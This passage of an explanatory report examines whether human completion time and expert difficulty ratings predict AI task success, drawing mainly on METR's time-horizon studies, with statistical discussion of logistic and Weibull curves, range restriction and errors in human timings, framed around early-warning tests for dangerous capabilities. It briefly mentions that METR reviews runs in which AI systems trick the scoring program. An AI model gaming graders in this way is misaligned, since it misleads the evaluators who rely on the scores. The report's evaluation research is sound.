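# Human task duration and expert difficulty ratings as predictors of AI task success

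## Measures of human difficulty and how their predictions are scored

Companies that build AI systems, and the governments and laboratories that check on them, test what a system can do by giving it tasks such as fixing a bug, proving a theorem or breaking into a practice server. They usually grade tasks by how hard people find them, for example as four hours of an engineer's work or as a problem that one contestant in fifty solves. This grading reflects an expectation that AI systems will solve what is easy for people before what is hard for them. Researchers have tested this expectation on software work, hacking contests, mathematics olympiads, exams and office jobs, with mixed results.

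The expectation matters most in safety testing. Suppose a tester wants to know in advance when AI systems will be able to break into a well-defended company network unaided. Waiting until a system does it gives no warning, so the tester picks easier tasks of the same kind and treats the first success on them as an alarm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that this works only if AI systems solve the easier task first and the gap in difficulty is wide enough to leave time to act. They find that assumption in the safety policies of several leading developers and think the evidence for it is poor. The gap may be so small that both abilities appear between two rounds of testing, or the dangerous ability may appear without any easier one before it. *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets the stricter condition that a system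 that fails the easier task must be unable to do the dangerous one. The alarm is therefore unreliable if there is any way to do the dangerous task without being able to do the easier one.

The tester therefore has to guess the order in which AI systems will solve tasks that none can solve yet. Running today's systems on those tasks helps little because every run fails. But people can already do many of them, so the tester can measure in advance how hard they are for people.

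### Five measures and their cost

Human completion time, the time a skilled person takes to finish a task successfully, is the most direct measure of difficulty and the most expensive. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has built its best-known work on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 800 timed attempts at 148 tasks by software, machine-learning and security professionals, 2,529 hours in all. At $144 an hour, the paper's figure for an engineer's pay, that labour would cost about $360,000. METR (2026) later described both writing the tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive".

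Even measured completion times depend on judgment. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. The ordinary average would be about 25% higher. METR also drops failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR's later comparison of different fields, instead counts a low human success rate as extra difficulty. The choice of whom to time can matter far more than these rules. On a few issues in METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

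Having an expert read a task and estimate how long it would take is much less work than timing someone doing it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source projects, includes such estimates, and Kwa and colleagues checked a few of them. Four fixes that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two estimated at one to four hours took two to three hours. Part of the discrepancy on the short fixes arises because the annotators had in mind an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, unlike the contractors. Estimates also fill gaps in timed data, mostly for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

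A difficulty rating is a grade or number that experts assign or that contest organisers compute from results. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines how a developer might argue that its system gives hackers no serious help. It relies on expert grades, and its pass marks correspond to tiers of human attacker, starting with the "Technical Non-Expert" and the "Cybersecurity Apprentice". Such grades cost little, but they have no natural unit, so nobody can say whether the step from the first tier to the second is as large as the step from the second to the third.

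The solve rate is the share of people who solve a problem. It is free to obtain when an exam or contest has already taken place, but expensive otherwise. For example, in *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021) allowed up to 200 paid online workers into the first round, screened out careless workers over several rounds, and ended with 27.

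The last measure is first-solve time, the time until the first team in a competition solves a challenge. It is convenient because organisers already record it. But it reflects the fastest of many teams rather than a typical professional, and it depends on how many teams entered and which challenge they opened first. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers human times from AI results, treats first-solve times as the true human times for one set of hacking challenges.

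### Which tasks now, and which tasks next

"Human difficulty predicts AI success" can mean that a measure of human difficulty separates the tasks a given system solves today from those it fails, or that as systems improve, they solve tasks roughly in order of their difficulty for humans. Barnett and Thiergart similarly distinguish testing existing systems, which anyone with access can do directly, from forecasting future ones, which requires inference.

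Evidence that a measure predicts which tasks a current system solves can tell us almost nothing about whether it predicts the order in which later systems will solve the rest. Suppose a system solves the 60 out of 100 tasks that take people less than an hour and fails the other 40. Human completion time predicts these results perfectly, but the results would be the same whether the next system was about to solve the two-hour tasks or the twenty-hour ones. Testing the order requires running several generations of systems on the same tasks. A measure may also predict one system's results badly but get the long-run order about right, for example when a system with poor vision fails many tasks that people find trivial.

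Ordering tasks by difficulty also requires a rule for when a task counts as solved. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a system completes 80% of the time take humans a sixth to a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. The 80% figure is probably more useful for bug fixes, but a 10% success rate may be a concern when an attacker can attempt a break-in repeatedly.

### The logistic curve

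Most of the research links difficulty to success with one formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P is the chance of success, and a sets how sharply it falls as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. With a = 1, a system succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

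Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses this curve to estimate test takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together, from a table of who solved which questions. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same value of a. *CWE-bench* (2026) applies this model to eleven AI agents (models equipped with software that lets them act) that tried each of 250 security tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chance of success is 77% for the top group, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61% for a middle group and 42% for the rest. On a task one unit harder, the formula gives 55%, 37% and 21%.

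In the Rasch model, the curves of two tasks never cross. A task that is harder than another for a weak system is also harder for a strong one, so the order of difficulty is the same for all systems, present and future. When each task has its own discrimination parameter *a*, as in *BRIDGE*, curves can cross, and weak systems may do better on one task while strong systems do better on the other. Laverghetta and colleagues describe a further variant that adds a floor for lucky guesses, about 25% on a question with four choices.

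Contest ratings in chess and programming use the same curve, with an opponent's or a problem's rating as the difficulty. METR's time horizon also uses it, with the logarithm of human completion time as the difficulty.

That last substitution replaces AI difficulty, which researchers estimate from AI results, with a human measure. Researchers can check whether the two agree. *BRIDGE* fitted AI difficulty on METR's tasks and compared it with the logarithm of human time. The straight-line fit had an R² of 0.81, meaning that human time accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of AI difficulty went with 2.26 times the human time. This is strong agreement, though AI difficulty isn't a pure measure of how hard a task is either. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, point out that it reflects whatever makes systems fail or succeed, including broken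 tasks, over-strict scoring and familiarity from training.

### Comparing two orders

When a measure has no natural unit, researchers compare rankings. Suppose five tasks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in difficulty for people and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for an AI system.

| Task | Human rank | AI rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

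The squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (25 − 1)), which is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. Chance has a large effect with so few tasks, and a random shuffle of five tasks reaches 0.8 or more about once in fifteen tries.

Counting pairs of tasks makes the disagreement easier to see. Five tasks make ten pairs, and people and the AI system agree on which task is harder in eight of them. The two pairs they order differently are inversions. If task 5 is dangerous and task 4 is meant to warn of it, the warning comes too late, even though most researchers would be pleased with the correlation.

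A human measure should also be compared with predictors that take less work to obtain. Krsteski and Meyer predicted AI difficulty on 17 sets of agent tasks from the task descriptions and a language model's uncertainty about them, without using people or trial runs. The rank correlation was 0.40 when similar tasks were available for training and 0.23 on a set left out of training.

### Averages and single runs

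Kwa and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between human completion time and each task's AI success rate, averaged over all the models they tested. Because of this averaging, the figure does not measure how well human time predicts whether one system will succeed in one attempt at a task.

Averaging repeated runs can raise R² substantially even when the human measure stays the same. In an invented example, a system succeeds 80% of the time on the easy half of the tasks and 20% of the time on the hard half, and the human measure labels every task correctly. With one run per task, R² is only 0.36 because chance decides so many of the outcomes. Averaging eight independent runs per task raises it to 0.82.

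Real runs are not independent, however. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated runs of the same system on the same METR task. If results depended only on human time, the system's overall ability and luck, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Much of the scatter in single runs is therefore not luck. A system tends to succeed or fail consistently on a particular task for reasons that human time doesn't capture, and further runs will not average out their effect. Averaging over many different systems hides that effect, which is fine for forecasting total scores but not for a tester who relies on one alarm task.

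Scores for single attempts can also be misleading when they pool strong and weak systems. A common score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure; guessing gives 0.5. When Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty, so that the predictor had no information about the tasks, the AUC was still 0.715 because strong agents succeed more often. Adding only the benchmark each task came from raised it to 0.806.

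### Narrow ranges of tasks

A correlation also depends on how varied the tasks are. Suppose human and AI difficulty correlate at 0.9 over a wide range of tasks. If both have a variance of 1, human difficulty accounts for 0.81 of the variance in AI difficulty and other causes account for 0.19. If only tasks from a narrower band are kept, so that the standard deviation of human difficulty falls to a quarter, the variance it contributes falls to a sixteenth, about 0.05, while the other causes still contribute 0.19. The correlation becomes the square root of 0.05 / 0.24, or about 0.46.

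METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in human time. A benchmark whose tasks run from half an hour to five hours spans a factor of ten, a quarter of METR's range on a logarithmic scale. The same relationship between human time and AI success could produce a correlation of magnitude 0.9 on METR's tasks and 0.46 on the narrower benchmark.

Psychologists call this range restriction and know it from selection tests, where they see job or exam results only for the people who were selected. According to *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, it makes correlations too low and makes studies appear to disagree when they do not. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt complained of a "time-honoured fallacy" in this area more than half a century ago. Formulas can correct for range restriction,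 but they assume a straight-line relationship with even scatter. According to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, earlier work had not examined them for yes-or-no outcomes, and most AI results are of this kind.

The assumption of a straight-line relationship can also fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI difficulty well over METR's whole suite but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, where the fitted curve is nearly flat. Correcting for range would not fix this in a study confined to tasks of that length. Laverghetta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the solve rates of people and language models on questions about the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but −0.28 on questions about negating prefixes and similar word forms. People had answered over 90% of the latter correctly, which left almost no variation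 in human difficulty to compare with the models' results, though the models' known weakness with negation may also have contributed.

An alarm task should be only somewhat easier than the dangerous task it warns of, so anyone choosing one is almost always working within a narrow range of difficulty. In the same favourable case (a correlation of 0.9, tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 10,000, and bell-shaped scatter), a task that takes people ten times as long as another is also harder for AI about 90% of the time. If it takes people only twice as long, that falls to about 65%.

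## Human completion time and AI success on METR's software tasks

METR's software tasks are the most favourable test of whether human completion time predicts AI success. The tasks are self-contained, a program scores them, and they take people from a few seconds to more than a day. METR has also tested many generations of AI systems on them, so the results are evidence about the order in which systems come to solve tasks as well as what any one system can do.

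### Tasks and timing

The 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues combined three suites of tasks. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard machine-learning engineering problems. The third suite, SWAA (software atomic actions), has 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote SWAA to measure models from before 2023, which were too weak for longer tasks.

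The shortest tasks are trivial for a programmer. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, ideally thirtyfold, by rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics chip.

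METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities. It generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and asked them to finish as fast as they could. On the SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 did, so METR had three or four successful times to average for each timed task. METR instead counts all seven RE-Bench problems as eight-hour tasks, and an AI system passes one if it matches the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

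In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. They fall into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks, according to a note on modelling choices by METR (2026). Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempted each task. METR used an expert's value for the 29% of tasks (about 66) that had no valid timing, for example because too few people had succeeded. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI systems on the larger collection, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

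METR runs each AI system on each task six to eight times and records each run as a pass or a fail. Staff review suspicious runs to check whether the system tricked the scoring program, and change the score if necessary. METR also divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 20 counts about four and a half times as much as a family of one, rather than 20 times.

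### The correlation between human time and AI success

Kwa and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 beside their plot and about 0.80 in their text, based on success rates averaged over 16 models released between 2019 and 2025. In its announcement of the result, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR described human time as "strongly predictive of model success".

This averaging makes the R² a poor guide to single runs but more relevant to early warning. The models cover six years of development, so a task's average success rate roughly reflects how many generations of models can do it. A task that even GPT-2 solved in 2019 has an average near 100%, while one that only the newest model can solve has an average below 10%. A high R² therefore means that successive models came to solve the tasks in roughly the order of their human completion times. The models also tend to succeed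 on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs of models.

Part of the correlation may come from how METR assembled the collection. Tasks of less than a minute are single steps, whereas most longer ones require many actions in a row, and success rates drop abruptly at the boundary between the two kinds. That drop alone would produce a correlation with human time even if length made no difference among the longer tasks. METR also mostly writes tasks that current models cannot do but might manage in a year or two, and it acknowledges that this may bias the selection. If task writers discard long tasks that models already solve, the remaining long tasks will be harder for AI than long tasks in general.

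The boundary between suites can't be the whole explanation, though. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the relationship, AI difficulty kept rising with human time from 30 minutes upwards, a range with no single-step tasks. Task selection is harder to rule out, because it could have an effect at any task length.

### From the logistic curve to the time horizon

To summarise one system's results in a single number, METR puts human completion time into the logistic curve. The difficulty of a task becomes log₂ t, where t is its human completion time, and the system's ability becomes log₂ h:

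P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

METR chooses the h and β that best fit the system's successes and failures. If a task's human time t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of human time lowers the log odds of success by β.

For a system with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a one-hour task is one doubling below the horizon, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or 65%. An eight-hour task is two doublings above it, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or 23%.

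| Human completion time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The same formula gives the task length for any other success rate q:

log₂ t = log₂ h − ln(q / (1 − q)) / β

For 80% success, ln(0.8 / 0.2) is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Halving two hours 2.31 times gives a horizon of about 24 minutes. The same calculation for 10% success gives about 25 hours, so the same system's horizon can be minutes, hours or a full day, depending on the success rate required.

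The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the curve's slope. The ratio of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found corresponds to slopes between 0.69 and 0.54. These slopes are shallow, so success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Even on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, a system fails at least a fifth of the time. One possible explanation for the curve's approximate shape is that agents fail at a constant rate as they work.

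The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks independently. METR warns that a system that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. Horizons at much higher success rates cannot be measured reliably. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each length range, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of tasks were broken, no system could reach 99% success at any length.

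The time horizon measures task difficulty in hours of human work. It is often mistaken for the length of time an AI system can work unaided, but AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining easy tasks does not make a harder one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of 1,000 one-hour maths problems, which METR would treat as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

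### Variation among tasks of the same length

A 50% success rate at a given length could mean that the system has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never the other half. METR looked at this for GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and was inconsistent on the rest.

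If GPT-5 had had an even chance on each of these tasks, six independent runs would all have given the same result on only about 3% of them. In METR's results, all six runs agreed on about two thirds. This is consistent with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that runs were unanimous in 83% of cases across all systems and tasks. So for tasks with lengths near a system's horizon, human time is a poor predictor of which ones the system will complete.

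A tester who based an alarm on a single two-hour task would have had about a one-in-three chance of picking one that GPT-5 never solves. With five unrelated tasks of that length, the chance that GPT-5 never solves any of them falls below 1%.

The variation may also distort the horizons. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. On this view, METR's figures apply to a task of typical difficulty for its length. Real tasks of that length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Moss adds that the correction would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers every system's horizon similarly.

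A tenfold error seems too large. METR fits its curve to the pooled results of easy and hard tasks, so variation in difficulty already makes the fitted slope shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, their success curves for the strongest systems nearly matched those from the simpler analysis. Still, there is little reason to trust an 80% horizon as much as a 50% one.

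### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their main model, the logarithm of the odds that system j succeeds on task i is

α(j) − β × θ(i)

Here α(j) is the system's ability and θ(i) is the task's difficulty for AI. The difficulty has three parts:

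θ(i) = f(log₂ t(i)) + family effect + task effect

The function f converts human time into AI difficulty. It is a smooth curve, fitted to the data, that never falls as human time increases. METR's assumption is the special case in which f is a straight line. The family effect covers whatever makes a group of similar tasks unusually easy or hard, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The model also treats repeated runs of one system on one task as correlated, so eight identical failures do not count as eight separate pieces of evidence.

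To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they repeatedly held out a fifth of the task families, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the results on the held-out families. The new model predicted better on all 12 measures than a version of METR's method that uses one slope for all systems, which had itself predicted better than METR's original on 11 of the 12. For most individual systems the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and much of the overall gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

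The fitted curve explains why. It is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks of any length, a system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon. Since the curve cannot fall, it would also be flat if the longer tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range were a little easier for AI.

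Allowing a task's difficulty for AI to differ from its human completion time moved horizons outside METR's published margins of error for some systems whose horizons fall in the flat stretch. METR had thought this relatively unlikely. The horizons of the strongest systems barely changed, because they are well past 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian nonetheless conclude that "predictiveness is strong" on METR's tasks as a whole. They call it strong if human time explains at least as much of the variation in AI difficulty as everything else combined, which requires a correlation of about 0.71 or more, since 0.71 squared is one half. METR's tasks meet this standard overall, but not within the range that takes humans 2 to 30 minutes. The standard is sensible for a measure of progress but low for an alarm, because a predictor could meet it and still leave half of the variation between tasks unexplained.

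Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled the abilities α(j), which are estimated from which tasks each system solves, to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The match was almost exact, with an R² of 0.996, and closer than the match between the chart and their own time horizons. METR's chart is therefore a good record of growing ability even where its conversion into hours of human work is wrong. But the conversion has to be right to predict whether a system that can do four-hour tasks will soon do sixteen-hour ones.

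### Errors in the human times

All of these results take the human completion times as given, but those times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through METR's whole calculation.

The known bias with the largest effect arises because METR drops failed human attempts. METR drops them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting failures raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

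Having only a few attempts per task matters less. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the margins of error on the horizons widened by 14%. Random errors in the times largely cancel out across many tasks, but they weaken the correlation between human time and AI success, so the R² would probably be somewhat higher with perfectly measured times.

Differences between people are more serious if they all shift the results in the same direction. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a two-hour horizon could be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4 hours 36 minutes.

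The gap between newcomers and people who know the code is larger still. On the issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Kwa and colleagues also ran AI systems on these issues, and the systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project might do the same work in 7 to 24 minutes.

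None of this changes the trend much. In every variation ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10%. This is because task lengths span a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, while an error of a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings. Even if the human times were right for the shortest tasks and gradually drifted to 2.3 times too long for the longest, the doubling time would be off by only about 9%.

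The same error matters much more over a shorter range. Going from two hours to 32 hours takes only four doublings, so a drift of 1.2 doublings within that range would distort the rate of progress by about 30%. Recent systems have covered this range, and METR has the fewest measured times there. METR concedes that if it has consistently misjudged the long tasks, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

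Kwa and colleagues' own results contain an example of such a distortion. When they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated the completion times, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks over the same period. They suspect that the annotators underestimated how long the easier fixes in particular would take, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured improvement too fast.

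If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, its time estimates for the long tasks would be too low, and the true horizons of recent systems would be longer than the published ones. This possible bias remains untested. ErnestScribbler considers it the only one that could change the doubling time and has asked METR for the data to check.

### Current horizons and longer tasks

The 50% time horizon has grown from seconds to days. The figures below come from successive versions of METR's tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

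| System | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | – | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | METR |
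| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – | Faisal |

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than the horizon of any single system. If METR chose tasks that were unusually easy for their length, every system's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, and the rate of growth would hardly change.

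Progress then sped up. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, because the collection contains few very long tasks, and many of those have human completion times that were estimated rather than measured.

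The intervals are wide because METR can locate a horizon only if it has tasks that the system mostly solves and longer ones that it mostly fails. As systems came to solve nearly every task, too few failures remained to show where the curve crosses 50%. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated". In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

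METR published results from a new task collection on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the collection adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which models do worse. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

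Most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, as Faisal also notes. The newest horizons therefore depend mainly on experts' estimates, which could be wrong in the same direction for all the longest tasks. If they were off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler used for differences between people, a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

If the 3.6-month doubling continues, the horizon will reach a month of human work (167 hours by METR's count) about seven months after reaching 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues had projected that milestone for between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But this assumes that tasks keep getting harder for AI at the same rate as human time increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks beyond the 30 hours covered by the older collection should follow the same relationship. If the relationship flattens again, as it did between 2 and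 30 minutes, systems could go from week-long to month-long tasks with very little improvement, and success on week-long tasks would give hardly any warning of success on month-long ones.

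## Why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks

METR's logistic curve describes how fast success falls as human completion time increases, but not why. A tester who wants early warning needs to know the cause, because it determines how far results on shorter tasks apply to longer ones.

### The half-life proposal

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human completion time. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive isotope decays with time:

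P = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's human completion time and h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

Agents would fail more often on longer tasks if each task were a chain of short steps and failing any step ruined the whole task. This would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

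The formula has one adjustable parameter, while METR's has two, so it makes a testable prediction. Setting 2^(−t/h) to 0.8 gives t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322, so every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR had reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise.

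GPT-5 fits less well. Its 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's actual figure was 25 minutes, with a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes, according to the forum user tdko in *tdko's Shortform*.

That interval includes 44, so GPT-5's result alone does not refute the proposal. Kwa and colleagues found stronger evidence against it: 80% horizons were only a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons. But METR's method causes some of the shortfall. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a penalty in the fitting procedure made every curve too shallow until March 2026, which generally lowered 80% horizons. Errors in the human times also lower 80% horizons, and correcting for these errors might raise them by about 20%.

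Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the fitted logistic curve, which would otherwise give such failures a probability near zero. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

The result also depends on which tasks are used. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refits METR's data on both versions of the task collection. The fitted slopes imply that GPT-5's 80% horizon is 29% of its 50% horizon on the original tasks, close to the predicted 32%, but only 17% on the enlarged collection.

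### Weibull curves and falling failure rates

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive, allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

P = exp(−ln 2 × (t/h)^k)

When the shape k is 1, this is the half-life formula. The failure rate falls as the task proceeds if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The 80% horizon is 0.322^(1/k) times the 50% horizon. If k is 0.65, that ratio is 0.175, which gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, almost exactly the reported figure. The failure rate ten hours into a task is then 45% of the rate one hour in.

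A second adjustable parameter can match any single ratio, so the agreement on GPT-5 is weak evidence by itself. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's full results and found shape parameters below 1 for every AI system, with leading systems between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. More capable systems had lower failure rates throughout, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value.

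The shape of 0.37 for humans matches a pattern Ord had noticed in METR's data. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. A shape of 0.37 predicts 22%.

Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate, mainly because every system's shape parameter was below 1, which means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. If a person and an AI system had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Hamilton suggests this is because people are better at correcting their own errors.

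However, the Weibull curve does not fit better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that each curve fit better for seven systems. METR also found the two about equally accurate at predicting results on task families left out of the fitting.

### Mixing tasks of different difficulty

All of these fits compare success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks. In November 2026, Zhao objected that this comparison cannot show how the risk of failure changes within a single task. Ord had raised this as a possibility in a 2025 footnote.

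Suppose there are two kinds of task, equally common at every length. An agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind and 8 hours on the other, and its failure rate on each kind is constant.

| Human completion time | Success, 30-minute half-life | Success, 8-hour half-life | Success, all tasks | Apparent failure rate per hour since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% | 42% |
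| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 11% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 8% |

In the first row, the last column starts from 100% success at zero length. The agent's apparent failure rate in the pooled results falls from 42% an hour to 8% because the agent almost never completes the longer tasks of the harder kind. Nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier kind, where its failure rate is about 8% an hour. Someone who saw only the pooled results would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more dependable as it works.

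The pooled curve in this example has a 50% horizon of 91 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.22, which is within the range Kwa and colleagues reported and corresponds to a Weibull shape of about 0.75. So a mixture of just two kinds of task can reproduce the pattern that led Ord to stop assuming a constant failure rate.

Zhao proves more generally that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, METR's logistic curve could come either from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks whose failure rates all rise as the agent works. A Weibull shape below 1 is therefore no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task.

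The same problem affects the comparison with people. METR's human curve pools people with different skill levels, and Ord had pointed out that such a pool would show a falling failure rate even if each person's rate were constant.

### What repeated runs and step-level records can settle

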